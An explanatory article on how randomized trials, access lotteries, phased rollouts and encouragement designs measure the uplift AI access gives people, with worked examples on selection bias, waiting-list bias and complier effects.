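# Measuring what AI access adds to human capability with lotteries and randomized rollouts

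## What uplift is, and why random access measures it

Uplift is the change that access to an AI system causes in what people can do, compared with a stated alternative. An office worker may write reports faster with a chatbot than without one, and a beginner in a laboratory may get further through an experiment with a chatbot than with a search engine. Uplift can also be zero or negative, since a tool can waste its users' time or mislead them. Employers want to know the uplift before they pay for licences. AI developers and governments want to know it so they can judge whether a new model would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network.

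Researchers usually try to measure uplift with a randomized controlled trial, in which chance alone decides who gets the AI system (the treatment group) and who does not (the control group). They can assign participants by coin toss in a laboratory, or hold an access lottery, in which people apply for scarce places and the losers serve as the control group.

The amount of uplift depends on the "stated alternative" in the definition. A chatbot might add a great deal to what someone can do with pen and paper but very little to what they can do with a search engine. In safety research, both groups can usually search the internet and only the treatment group also has AI, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models. The AI company Anthropic explains that the fair comparison is with whatever help is easiest to get, which is the internet.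 "What people can do" also needs to be specified. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says that uplift "is not well defined" and recommends that researchers record success at several points along a task instead of judging only at the end whether uplift occurred.

### Why comparing users with non-users fails

An easier method than a lottery is to compare people who use AI with people who don't. Suppose a company offers a coding assistant to its 100 programmers and lets each decide whether to use it. Half of the programmers are fast and half are slow, and the assistant would let each of them finish exactly one more task a week.

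| | Programmers | Weekly tasks without AI | Weekly tasks with AI | Number who choose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50 | 10 | 11 | 40 |
| Slow | 50 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

A manager who compares the two groups finds that users finish 10 tasks a week on average and non-users 6, an apparent uplift of four tasks when the true uplift is one. Users would have finished three more tasks than non-users even without the assistant, because fast programmers were more eager to have it. Economists call this self-selection, and the error it produces selection bias. With 100,000 programmers choosing in the same proportions, the manager would still measure an uplift of four tasks, and would trust the result more. The bias can also run the other way. If 40 of the slow programmers and 10 of the fast ones had taken the assistant, users would average 7 tasks and non-users 9, and a tool that helps everybody would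 seem to reduce output by two tasks a week.

At a large Norwegian public agency, the programmers who took up Copilot, an AI coding assistant, were already adding more code than their colleagues before they had it. *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot* (Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues, 2025) followed 39 developers there for a year before and a year after the agency introduced the tool in September 2023. In the year before, the 25 future users added 188 lines of code a week and the 14 non-users added 80. In the year after, the users added about 200 and the non-users about 70. Comparing the groups only after the rollout would suggest that Copilot nearly tripled output, when most of the gap already existed. The study found no statistically significant change in the users' activity after they adopted Copilot, but with 39 people it could easily have missed a modest one. It is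 therefore better evidence about who adopts Copilot than about the tool's effect.

The same pattern appeared at a much larger scale during Microsoft's rollout of two coding agents in early 2026. Engineers who had been submitting two or more pull requests (sets of code changes sent for review) a week had 34% higher odds of trying one of the tools than engineers who had submitted none (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*). Outside software, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) links adoption to education, working hours and motivation. Motivation is hard to account for because personnel records rarely contain it.

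A careful analyst can correct for all this to some extent, but any such correction rests on an assumption about what the analyst has not seen. Murphy-Hill and colleagues used the output of engineers who never used the agents to predict what adopters would have produced without them, and estimated that adopters merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. They then repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier, in October 2025, and found roughly no effect, as they should have. This is a good check, but it can't catch everything. If the adopters happened to be working on a product that shipped in the spring, their output would have risen anyway, and the method would have attributed the increase to the tool. The researchers acknowledge this, and that adopters select themselves.

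### Potential outcomes and the random draw

Statisticians state the problem precisely by defining two potential outcomes for each person. Y(1) is the result the person would get with access, and Y(0) is the result they would get without it. The effect of access on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). A fast programmer in the example has Y(1) = 11 and Y(0) = 10, so the effect is one task.

If a programmer has the AI assistant this week, we can observe what she does with it, but not what she would have done that week without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Comparing her with herself last month doesn't solve the problem, because she was doing different work then.

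Individual effects are therefore out of reach, but the average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is not. (E stands for the average over a group.) The manager's comparison of users with non-users splits into two parts:

average result of users − average result of non-users = average effect on users + (users' average Y(0) − non-users' average Y(0))

The term in brackets is the selection bias, which is the difference there would have been between users and non-users if nobody had had the tool. In the example, the users would have averaged 9 tasks without AI, so the equation becomes 10 − 6 = 1 + (9 − 6). A second bias arises if the people who gain most from the tool are also the ones who sign up. Even a perfect estimate of the effect on users then overstates what the tool would do for everyone. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that without randomization such biases can be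 arbitrarily large.

Suppose the company instead draws 50 names from a hat. The draw doesn't depend on who is fast, motivated or likely to gain, so on average it puts 25 fast and 25 slow programmers in each group. The treatment group then averages 8.5 tasks and the control group 7.5, and the difference is the true effect of one task. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) describes such assignment as statistically independent of both potential outcomes. If assignment is independent and everyone had some chance of landing in either group, the treatment group's average result recovers the average Y(1) for everybody, and the control group's recovers the average Y(0). The draw also balances, on average, traits that nobody measured or thought of, which no statistical correction can guarantee. Jerzy Neyman wrote down potential outcomes for randomized experiments in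 1923, and Rubin's *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974) extended the reasoning to studies without a random draw.

That argument holds only on average. A single draw can easily put 29 fast programmers in the treatment group and 21 in the control group, and then the measured effect is 1.8 tasks instead of 1. About one draw in six would be at least that lopsided, in one direction or the other. Unlike errors from self-selection, chance errors shrink as the groups grow, and researchers can calculate their likely size, which gives the margin of error around a trial's result.

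The lottery randomizes only access, so it guarantees a fair comparison only between people who were offered AI and people who weren't. Some winners will never open the tool and some losers will find another one, so the effect of being offered AI differs from the complier effect. The complier effect is the average effect of use on people who use AI only because they were offered it. If researchers lose control of who gets access, selection bias returns.

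### Differences and ratios

In many trials the outcome is whether the participant completes the task, so the average result in each group is a success rate. The two common ways to compare these rates are to subtract one from the other, which gives a difference in percentage points, or to divide one by the other, which gives a ratio.

Choosing between the ratio and the difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose that AI access raises success on a hard task from 1% to 3%, and on an easier task from 30% to 50%. The hard task shows the larger uplift by ratio (3 times against about 1.7), but the easier task shows the larger uplift by difference (20 percentage points against 2). Among 1,000 people attempting each task, AI would add 200 successes on the easier one and 20 on the hard one. "AI triples success" and "AI adds two percentage points" would both be accurate headlines about the hard task,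 but they would give readers quite different impressions.

Medical statisticians have argued over this for decades. According to *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for one type of medical trial, ratios tend to be steadier when the starting rate changes, so they carry over better from one population to another. The same guideline warns that a ratio alone can make an effect on a rare outcome look bigger than it is. Nor can a tripling carry over to a task on which half the people already succeed. Ratios also depend on whether one counts successes or failures. On the hard task, the same change that triples the success rate lowers the failure rate only from 99% to 97%, a ratio close to 1.

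*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the main guideline for reporting randomized trials in medicine, recommends reporting both an absolute and a relative figure for every yes-or-no outcome. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites earlier reviews in which only 8 to 20% of trials did so. For AI, reporting both matters most where success is rare and dangerous. Even both figures are not enough in those cases, because neither includes how many people will try or how bad one success would be.

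### What other tests measure

Most tests of AI systems don't assign access at random, and many involve no users. A benchmark scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. It is easy to repeat on the next model, but a high score in biology doesn't show whether the model makes a person any better at biology. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke an AI system into harmful or forbidden behaviour. This can uncover a rare and serious failure, but it doesn't estimate what typical users would achieve with and without the system. Self-reports record what people believe the tool did for them. Stray and colleagues found that the Norwegian developers' sense of their own productivity did not match the record of their code. Lines of code are also a poor measure of productivity, so the mismatch doesn't prove the developers wrong.

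### Three kinds of validity

A random draw protects a study against only one kind of mistake. Researchers sort mistakes by three kinds of validity, a classification that *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adopts from social science.

Internal validity concerns whether access caused the difference among these people, under these conditions. Randomization addresses this question directly, but internal validity can still fail, for instance if lottery winners pass the assistant's answers to colleagues in the control group.

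External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the study that produced it. A result from 100 programmers at one company, using one version of one tool, may not hold for lawyers, or for the same programmers after a year of practice.

Construct validity concerns whether the study measures what it claims to measure. Merged pull requests are easy to count, but Murphy-Hill and colleagues admit that the count rewards small, frequent changes and can miss a loss of quality. Randomizing access, however well done, does not fix this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for the field, describes a well-identified effect on a badly chosen outcome as "a credible answer to the wrong question". The same document adds a fourth kind, statistical conclusion validity, which is weakened when a study is too small or tests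 too many things at once.

### The people who run these studies

Much of what researchers know about running uplift trials is unpublished, partly for security reasons and partly for commercial ones. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people with experience of such studies and interviewed the 16 who agreed. They then sorted the difficulties these people described by the kind of validity each one threatens. The May 2026 version of their paper covers 16 studies, 15 of them randomized. Biology was the most common subject, with six studies, and seven of the 16 looked at least in part at worst-case misuse. The studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Splitting 110 people evenly puts 55 in each group, which is a small number for a task on which 1% succeed.

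The sample of 16 interviewees is small and lopsided. Fourteen worked at American institutions and only one at an AI company, even though AI companies run some of the trials that matter most for decisions about releasing a model. But three of the studies discussed were never expected to be published, and outsiders would probably have no other way to learn about them.

The mix of subjects helps explain why the word "uplift" causes confusion. In safety research it suggests danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy, which sets its danger threshold at "material uplift" towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, beyond what public tools already offer, and criticizes the policy for never stating how much uplift is material. In research on work, the word just means higher output. AISI, the British government's AI Security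 Institute, has used the same kind of randomized trial to test whether a chatbot makes people more productive at ordinary work tasks.

In both fields, the word "uplift" also implies that the effect is positive. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies, such as a trial of software developers, find no improvement. For the same reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* prefers "treatment effect", which can be positive or negative, to "uplift" as its main label.

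## Ways of assigning access by chance

MIT OpenCourseWare's *How to Randomize I*, a lecture on running field experiments, lists four ways to assign access at random: a basic lottery, a phase-in, a rotation and encouragement. An organizer can combine them. Which one suits an AI trial depends mostly on whether the organizer can refuse anyone the tool, and for how long.

### Lotteries for scarce places

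One of the best-documented access lotteries allocated public health insurance. In 2008 Oregon had money to add about 10,000 adults to its Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, and expected far more to apply. It opened a list for five weeks, and 89,824 people signed up. Between March and September the state held eight draws and selected 35,169 people from 29,664 households. Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues (2012), in *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, compared winners with losers about a year later and found that winners used more health care, had less medical debt and reported better health. Winning gave people only the right to apply, and about 30% of winners enrolled, so these differences are intention-to-treat effects (average differences between people offered access and people not offered it).

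The state's computer drew individual names, but a win covered the whole household, so someone who signed up with a partner had two chances to win. Based on the group sizes that Finkelstein and colleagues report, a person who signed up alone had about a 34.5% chance of winning and a person in a pair about 57%, which matches the probability that at least one of two names is drawn (1 − 0.655²). As a result, 33% of the winners came from two-person households but only 16% of the losers did. If couples are healthier or richer than single people, some of that difference would show up as an effect of the insurance in a simple comparison of winners with losers.

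Finkelstein and colleagues corrected for this in every analysis by comparing winners with losers from households of the same size. They also accounted for household members winning or losing together. Two people who share one draw provide less information than two people with a draw each, so a margin of error calculated as if everyone had a separate draw will be too narrow.

The appendices to *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* describe several more precautions. The researchers dropped 605 people who had more than one active entry on the list, because extra entries raised their odds of winning. Losers had no winning date from which to count later hospital visits, so the researchers assigned them random dates with the same distribution as the winners' dates. They also obtained the state's description of the draw and the key pieces of its code, reran the draw 500 times, and confirmed that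 the real winners resembled typical simulated ones. Researchers who receive only a list of winners from an AI company would benefit from asking for a similar description and code.

Repeated draws also make the odds unequal. If a company holds a new lottery for test access every month, the keenest applicants will enter most often and therefore win most often. Arnosti and Shi, in *Design of Lotteries and Waitlists for Affordable Housing Allocation*, derive the same pattern in a mathematical model of housing lotteries, where people with the worst alternatives enter more draws and get housing at higher rates. Researchers can still fairly compare the winners and losers of a single monthly draw, but if they pool the months and compare everyone who ever won with everyone who never did, the winners will be keener on average.

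### Unequal odds on purpose

An organizer may also want some applicants to have better odds. Suppose 120 programmers apply for 40 AI assistant licences. The company gives the 40 programmers on urgent projects a 50% chance and the other 80 a 25% chance. The programmers on urgent projects are faster and gain more from the assistant.

| | Applicants | Chance of winning | Winners | Losers | Weekly tasks with AI | Weekly tasks without AI |
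|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 40 | 50% | 20 | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| Others | 80 | 25% | 20 | 60 | 6 | 5 |

The assistant adds two tasks a week for priority applicants and one for the others, an average of 1.33 over all 120 people. Winners average 9 tasks a week and losers 6.25, so simply comparing them gives an uplift of 2.75 tasks, more than either group gained. This comparison is wrong because half of the winners are priority applicants, but only a quarter of the losers are.

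There are two standard ways to estimate the average gain correctly when applicants had different chances of winning. One is to compare winners with losers within each group and then average the differences, weighted by group size. A third of the applicants gain two tasks and two-thirds gain one, so the average gain is 1.33 tasks. The other is to weight each person by the inverse of the probability of their lottery result. A priority winner had a 50% chance of winning and counts as 1/0.5 = 2 people, and a non-priority winner had a 25% chance and counts as 1/0.25 = 4. A priority loser counts as 2, and a non-priority loser, who had a 75% chance of losing, counts as 1.33. The weighted winners then average 8 tasks and the weighted losers 6.67, so the difference is again 1.33.

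A common shortcut, an ordinary regression that simply adds an indicator for priority status, would give a slightly different answer here of 1.4 tasks. It gives extra weight to groups whose odds are close to 50%, because those groups contain the most information. The result is a valid average of the two effects, but not the average for the people who applied.

In 2009, while the Oregon researchers were still collecting survey answers, the state opened a second list, which gave some of their control group a chance to win. The researchers excluded answers that these new winners gave after learning they had won. They then used inverse weights to give more weight to people who had joined the new list and lost, so that these people stood in for the excluded winners. This affected only about 1% of respondents.

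Both methods require the organizer to record the odds, and both fail for anyone whose odds were 0% or 100%. If a company guarantees places to its largest customers, there are no comparable losers, so the lottery can't measure the effect on those customers. Odds close to 0% cause a milder problem, because a winner who had a 1% chance counts as 100 people and one unusual result can swing the whole estimate.

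### Randomized waiting lists

Some lottery winners turn down their offers. To avoid wasting those places, an organizer can use a randomized waiting list, ranking all applicants at random and making offers in that order until every place is filled. Researchers have often compared everyone who ever got an offer with everyone who never did. *Estimating the effect of treatments allocated by randomized waiting lists* (de Chaisemartin and Behaghel, 2015; final version 2020) showed that this comparison is biased, even though the ranks are random.

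Offers stop when somebody takes the last place, so the last person offered a place always accepts. This makes acceptors overrepresented, on average, in the offered group. Suppose five people are ranked at random for three places, and only one of them would decline an offer. If the decliner is ranked fourth or fifth, the first three people accept, leaving one acceptor and the decliner without offers. If the decliner is among the first three, the organizer makes a fourth offer. Three of the four people offered a place are then acceptors, and so is the one person left over. Averaged over the decliner's five equally likely positions, acceptors make up 85% of the offered group and 80% of the group without offers.

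This imbalance matters if people who accept and people who decline would have had different results anyway. If those who decline an AI assistant are mostly experts who don't need it, the offered group will have too few experts and the assistant will seem less useful than it is.

Pooling many waiting lists in the usual regression makes the problem worse, for the same reason that the shortcut above gave 1.4. The regression gives the most weight to lists where about half of the applicants got an offer. In the example, a list where three of the five people got offers counts for more than a list where four did, and acceptors are most over-represented in the lists with three offers.

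De Chaisemartin and Behaghel found that removing one acceptor from the offered group in each list solves the first problem. In the example, this brings the average share of acceptors to 80%, the same as in the group without offers. To avoid discarding data, they give every acceptor a weight of 1 − 1/S, where S is the number of places. With three places, each acceptor counts as two-thirds of a person, which removes one person in total. They then average across the lists, weighting each by its number of applicants, which solves the problem with pooling. The method requires at least two places on each list and more acceptors than places.

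The bias can be substantial when lists are short. In the supplement to their published paper, de Chaisemartin and Behaghel (2020) simulated 120 lists, each with ten places and 20 applicants, 12 of whom would accept an offer. The true effect was 0.2 standard deviations, and decliners would have done better than acceptors without the treatment. The usual comparison gave 0.135 on average and the corrected one 0.198. The bias shrinks as lists get longer, because one extra acceptor among thousands hardly matters. It would be negligible in a single lottery for 10,000 AI licences, but a company that fills ten places in each of 100 departments should use the correction.

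A simpler remedy is to compare only the people in the first round of offers with everyone ranked below them. This comparison is unbiased because being in the first round depends only on rank. But some people ranked below get offers later and use the treatment, which reduces the difference in treatment use between the two groups. Across the simulations, the corrected method had standard errors 28 to 57% smaller than the first-round comparison.

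These errors have affected published research. De Chaisemartin and Behaghel found 43 articles that used randomized waiting lists, and 22 of those articles used the flawed comparison. They reanalysed one, a study of farm training for former fighters in Liberia that used 70 lists. The estimated effects on employment barely changed, but the estimated reduction in the men's interest in mercenary work grew by half, and an effect on their ties to former commanders became statistically significant.

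### Randomizing within priority lists

Many organizers fill places from a waiting list by need rather than at random, because they want to serve the neediest people first. A housing lottery that passed over a homeless family for one at lower risk would defeat the programme's purpose. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (Lee, Sundberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes randomizing which queue a person joins rather than who gets a place. An applicant with a high risk score might have an 80% chance of joining the top queue, and one with a low score a 20% chance. Places then go as usual to the top queue first, and within each queue to whoever has waited longest.

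Researchers can compare people with similar recorded traits who did and didn't get a place, as long as the time they applied is otherwise unrelated to how they would fare. This condition often fails, since more people apply for housing during a recession, when everybody's prospects are worse. Researchers can then rely on the random choice of queue alone. Comparing people by the queue they joined gives the effect on those who would get a place from one queue but not from another.

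Lee and colleagues tested the design with records of 2,317 people from a housing programme in a large American county. It kept most of the priority for high-risk people and was slightly less precise than a plain lottery. However, they simulated the outcomes, so the test shows how the statistics behave but not how real applicants or caseworkers would. The method also assumes that outcomes depend on whether people get a place, not when they get it. This is doubtful for AI access, because someone who receives a tool in January has six more months of practice by the end of the year than someone who receives it in July.

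### Phased rollouts

An employer that intends to give everyone an AI tool may still be willing to randomize who gets it first. For example, a company could randomly sort its teams into three groups that receive an assistant in February, March and April. In February, researchers can compare the first group with the other two, and in March they can compare the first two groups with the third. By April, every team has the assistant, so there is no group without access to compare against. Researchers can still compare teams in their third month of use with teams in their first, but that measures the effect of two extra months of use rather than the effect of access. To measure the effect of a year of access, the company would have to keep the last group waiting for a year.

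A random order also doesn't prevent bias if people change their behaviour before their turn. A team that expects an assistant in March may put off tedious work in February, which lowers its output while it is a control and inflates the estimated uplift. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2021) therefore lists "no anticipation" as an assumption alongside random timing.

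The pace of a rollout affects how precisely researchers can measure the uplift. Early designs switched the same share of participants to the treatment in every period. According to *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023), a survey of such methods, later work found it better to start with a small share, speed up in the middle and slow down at the end. The survey also describes designs in which researchers discard data from the first period or two after each switch. For an AI tool, this would leave out the weeks when people are still learning to use it.

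Researchers usually have records from before the rollout and can use them to sharpen the estimate. For two groups, the general formula is:

uplift = (early group after − late group after) − β × (early group before − late group before)

Suppose the early teams averaged 8.2 tasks a week and the late teams 8.0 before the rollout, then 9.4 and 8.1 after the early teams received the assistant. If β is 0, the formula is the plain comparison and gives an uplift of 1.3 tasks. If β is 1, it subtracts the full earlier gap of 0.2 and gives 1.1, a method called difference-in-differences. If chance set the order, the earlier gap is zero on average, so any fixed β gives the right answer on average and the choice affects only the noise. Roth and Sant'Anna estimate the best β from the data. It is higher when past output is a better predictor of later output.

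Roth and Sant'Anna applied their method to a randomized rollout of training for police officers in Chicago. The original study had reported large falls in complaints against officers, but a statistical error had inflated the estimated falls. A corrected analysis with a standard method found no significant effect on complaints, but couldn't rule out a fall of up to 33%. Roth and Sant'Anna's method ruled out falls larger than 13% using the same data.

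### When managers choose the order

In most company rollouts, managers decide who goes first. They may pick the most enthusiastic teams or the ones with the most work, so a plain comparison again has the self-selection problem. Researchers usually turn to difference-in-differences, which allows the groups to start at different levels but requires parallel trends, meaning that without the tool both groups' results would have changed by the same amount. A well-known study of an AI assistant in customer support used a staggered rollout of this kind.

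The parallel-trends assumption can fail even when nothing unusual happens. Suppose a fast team gets a useless assistant, a slow team gets none, and both improve by 20% over the year for unrelated reasons. The fast team goes from 10 tasks a week to 12 and the slow team from 5 to 6. Difference-in-differences gives an uplift of (12 − 6) − (10 − 5) = 1 task a week, even though the tool did nothing. In percentages, the same calculation correctly gives zero. If the rollout order isn't random, researchers have to know whether trends would have been parallel in tasks or in percentages, and they may not be able to tell from the data.

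Roth and Sant'Anna point out that random timing is mathematically a stronger assumption than parallel trends, because it makes trends parallel on average, while parallel trends don't make the timing random. But a company can guarantee random timing by drawing lots. If managers choose the timing instead, readers have to take more on trust, because nobody can guarantee parallel trends.

Researchers can make such a rollout more credible by leaving out people who never got the tool and comparing only earlier with later recipients. Roth and Sant'Anna cite a study of American social security office closures, in which some factors predicted whether an office would close but none of them predicted when. Similarly, teams that never adopt an AI assistant may be very different from those that do, while the IT department's schedule may largely determine whether a team starts in March or May.

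AI companies often create this kind of variation by releasing a product to some users before others. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called these staged releases an underused opportunity. The practitioner argued that companies often can't serve everyone at once anyway, so working with academics to learn from the delay would add little burden. Researchers would also be able to study real users doing their usual work, without having to recruit anyone. Paskov and colleagues suggest that a release can serve as a natural experiment (a situation that resembles random assignment although no researcher arranged it) when server capacity, geography or customer tier determines who gets access first.

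Rollout timing is plausibly close to random when it depends on server capacity, but not when it depends on customer tier or country. People who pay for the most expensive plan are likely to be heavier and more skilled users, and countries that get a product first differ in many ways from those that get it later. A company could remove the doubt with almost no extra effort by randomizing the order within each tier and country. *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (2019) notes that analysts typically treat staggered releases as natural experiments after the fact, and that researchers have paid less attention to planning them in advance.

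### Random encouragement

When organizers can't withhold a tool, such as a free chatbot that anyone can open in a browser, they can still randomize encouragement to use it. Half of the participants, chosen at random, get a reminder, a training session or a free subscription, and everyone can still choose whether to use AI. Researchers then compare everyone who got the encouragement, including those who ignored it, with everyone who didn't.

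A nudge usually changes the behaviour of only a few people, which makes the effect of using AI harder to measure. If a reminder raises the share who use AI from 40% to 50%, and using AI adds one task a week, the encouraged group will average only a tenth of a task more per week than the other group. A trial needs about 100 times as many people to detect that difference as reliably as it would detect a difference of a full task.

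The design also fails if the nudge affects results other than through AI use. A training session on using a chatbot to write reports may also teach people to write better reports without it, and researchers would then credit the chatbot with the effect of the lesson. A free subscription is less likely to cause this problem. If a trial must include training, researchers can give the control group an equally long session on writing reports without AI, so that the groups differ mainly in what they learned about the tool.

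### A coin toss for each task

An organizer also has to decide whether the draw should assign individuals, groups or tasks. *Using Randomization in Development Economics Research* (Duflo, Glennerster and Kremer, 2006), a guide to field experiments, treats this level of randomization as a design question alongside sample size. Oregon's draw in effect assigned households, and a company might assign whole teams. A company can also randomize by task. For example, a programmer lists her next 20 tasks, and chance decides for each one whether she may use AI. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, used this design in its trials with software developers.

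The comparison is then between tasks done by the same person, so differences in skill between people no longer add noise. The trial therefore needs far fewer participants, which helps when they are expensive experts. But adding tasks doesn't make a small group more representative. Ten programmers who do 20 tasks each produce 200 results, but the experience of those ten may not be typical.

The coin toss should come after the programmer has described the task. If she knows that AI is forbidden, she may define a smaller task, and the two sets of tasks will no longer be alike. Even then, a task done with AI can affect the next one done without it. She may reuse code that the assistant wrote or apply a trick she learned from it, which speeds up the tasks without AI and lowers the measured uplift. A rotation, in which people alternate between weeks with AI and weeks without, has the same weakness,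 although a gap between the periods can reduce it.

Task-level randomization also can't measure gains that come from reorganizing a whole job around AI. A programmer who always has the assistant might take on projects she would otherwise have refused, or hand routine work to it overnight. She can't make these changes when a coin toss decides whether she may use AI for each task on a list she has already written.

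## When the offer of access differs from use

Some lottery winners never open the AI tool, just as about 70% of the winners in Oregon's insurance lottery never enrolled. Some losers use another AI tool or get access to the trial's tool on their own. Researchers call both noncompliance, even when nobody has broken a rule.

AI trials commonly include people who don't use the tool they are offered and control group members who use AI anyway. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an online experiment, 84% of the treatment group used the assistant provided, and an estimated 13% of the control group used an AI tool of their own. In the negotiation games of *Choose Your Agent* (2026), between 28% and 38% of the people who had an AI helper never used it to make a proposal.

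Researchers can still estimate two effects when AI use doesn't match the offer of access. The intention-to-treat effect covers everyone who got the offer, whether or not they used it. The complier effect covers only the people who used AI because of the offer. The two are linked by the first stage, which is the amount by which the offer raises the share of people who use AI.

### A worked example

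Suppose a company holds a lottery for access to an AI assistant and later measures every applicant's output. The applicants fall into three types, but the company can't tell which type each one is.

| | Share of applicants | When they use AI | Output without AI | Output with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-users | 20% | Win or lose | Unknown | 120 |
| Never-users | 30% | Never | 100 | Unknown |
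| Compliers | 50% | Only if they win | 100 | 112 |

Winners average 0.2 × 120 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.5 × 112 = 110. Losers average 0.2 × 120 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 104. The intention-to-treat effect is therefore 6. Among winners 70% use AI and among losers 20% do, so the first stage is 0.5. Dividing one by the other gives:

complier effect = intention-to-treat effect ÷ first stage = 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12

This equals the compliers' average gain. Always-users produce 120 and never-users produce 100 whether they win or lose, so neither type adds to the gap between winners and losers. The whole gap of 6 must come from the half of the applicants whose behaviour the lottery changed, which means they gained 12 each on average. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide for field experimenters, uses the same reasoning to turn an offer effect of 40 with 80% compliers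 into a complier effect of 50.

The company can't tell which applicants are compliers, since a winner who uses the assistant might be a complier or an always-user. But it can work out how many there are, using a method described in *Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014). The draw makes winners and losers alike on average, so the share of always-users among all applicants is the 20% of losers who use AI, and the share of never-users is the 30% of winners who don't. The remaining 50% are compliers.

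Comparing the people who used AI with the people who didn't brings back the usual selection bias. With equal numbers of winners and losers, users average 115.6 and non-users 100, but always-users might have produced more than 100 even without AI, so the difference of 15.6 may not be due to AI alone. Comparing winners who used the assistant with losers who used nothing gives 14.3 and has the same flaw.

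### The conditions behind the division

Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, proved that the ratio equals the complier effect under certain conditions, and Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1996, examined those conditions in more depth. Imbens's later review lists four:

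- Chance, or something as good as chance, decides who gets the offer.
- The offer changes how many people use the treatment (relevance).
- The offer affects results only by changing who uses the treatment (the exclusion restriction).
- The offer doesn't make anybody less likely to use the treatment (monotonicity).

Researchers also have to assume that one person's access doesn't affect another person's results, which often fails when colleagues work together.

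A sound lottery guarantees only random assignment. Researchers can check relevance by counting users in each group, but they can't confirm the other two conditions from the data, so they have to argue for them case by case. Imbens and Angrist illustrate the difficulty with the American draft lottery of the Vietnam era, which an earlier study had used to estimate how military service affected men's later earnings. Chance decided the draft numbers, but a man with an unlucky number might have enrolled in college to put off being drafted. The lottery could then have affected earnings through college as well as through service.

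**Training.** Many companies provide AI licences together with a course. Suppose the course alone raises every winner's output by 2, even for those who never use the assistant. Winners now average 112, so the intention-to-treat effect is 8 and the ratio is 16 instead of 12. Dividing by a first stage of 0.5 turns the course's effect of 2 into an error of 4. With a first stage of 0.1, the error would be 20. The intention-to-treat effect of 8 is still correct, but as the effect of a licence plus a course. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a similar warning about trials that provide AI together with a structured workflow and give the control group neither.

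Participants who know whether they won access to AI may change how hard they try. A drug trial can use a placebo to hide which group patients are in, but the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said this is often impossible with AI, because people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Winners may try harder because they expect the tool to help, or because they want the trial to succeed so that they can keep it. Losers may get discouraged, which inflates the estimated uplift, or work harder to prove that they can do without AI, which reduces it. These reactions also distort the intention-to-treat effect. The difference between the groups is real, but part of it would disappear once everyone had the tool, because no one would be reacting to having lost the lottery.

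The calculation assumes that always-users do equally well whether they win or lose. Jones, in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, argues that this assumption is likely to fail in some common settings, and AI access looks like one. An always-user who loses might pay for an ordinary chatbot, while one who wins gets a company version that can search internal files. If the company version raises always-users' output from 120 to 125, winners average 111 and the ratio becomes 14. The extra 2 comes from people who would have used AI even if they had lost.

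Use usually varies in degree. Suppose winning the lottery leads 30% of applicants to use the assistant all month and gain 18, and another 20% to try it once and gain 3. The intention-to-treat effect is 6 (0.3 × 18 + 0.2 × 3). Dividing it by the share who opened the assistant gives 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12, the average gain across heavy and one-time users. Dividing it by the share who used it regularly gives 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20, which overstates their gain of 18. In *Accounting for Dropouts in Evaluations of Social Programs*, Heckman, Smith and Taber showed that the usual correction typically fails in job programmes when people receive part of the treatment before they drop out. It is safer to count any use and report how much there was. *Two Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects* extends the method to treatments that vary in amount, such as hours of use.

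Monotonicity, the assumption that an offer of AI doesn't stop anyone from using AI, seems hard to violate. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes it as naturally satisfied in its customer-service experiment, because only the treatment group could open the assistant. The assumption is less safe where people have their own chatbots. Suppose 10% of applicants would use their favourite chatbot if they lost the lottery but no AI if they won, because winners may use only the company's assistant and these people dislike it. Suppose also that AI is worth 30 to them and 12 to the compliers, who make up 50% of applicants. The intention-to-treat effect is then 0.5 × 12 − 0.1 × 30 = 3, and the first stage is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Their ratio is 7.5, which is less than the gain in either group. As de Chaisemartin (2017) explains, the ratio in such cases is a weighted difference between two effects, which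 can be very misleading.

### The cost of low take-up

Suppose that only 10% of the applicants are compliers instead of 50%, and that they still gain 12 each. The first stage falls to 0.1, and the gap between winners and losers falls to 1.2, one-fifth of its earlier size. To measure this smaller gap with the same relative precision, researchers need a margin of error one-fifth as wide. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so the trial needs 5² = 25 times as many participants.

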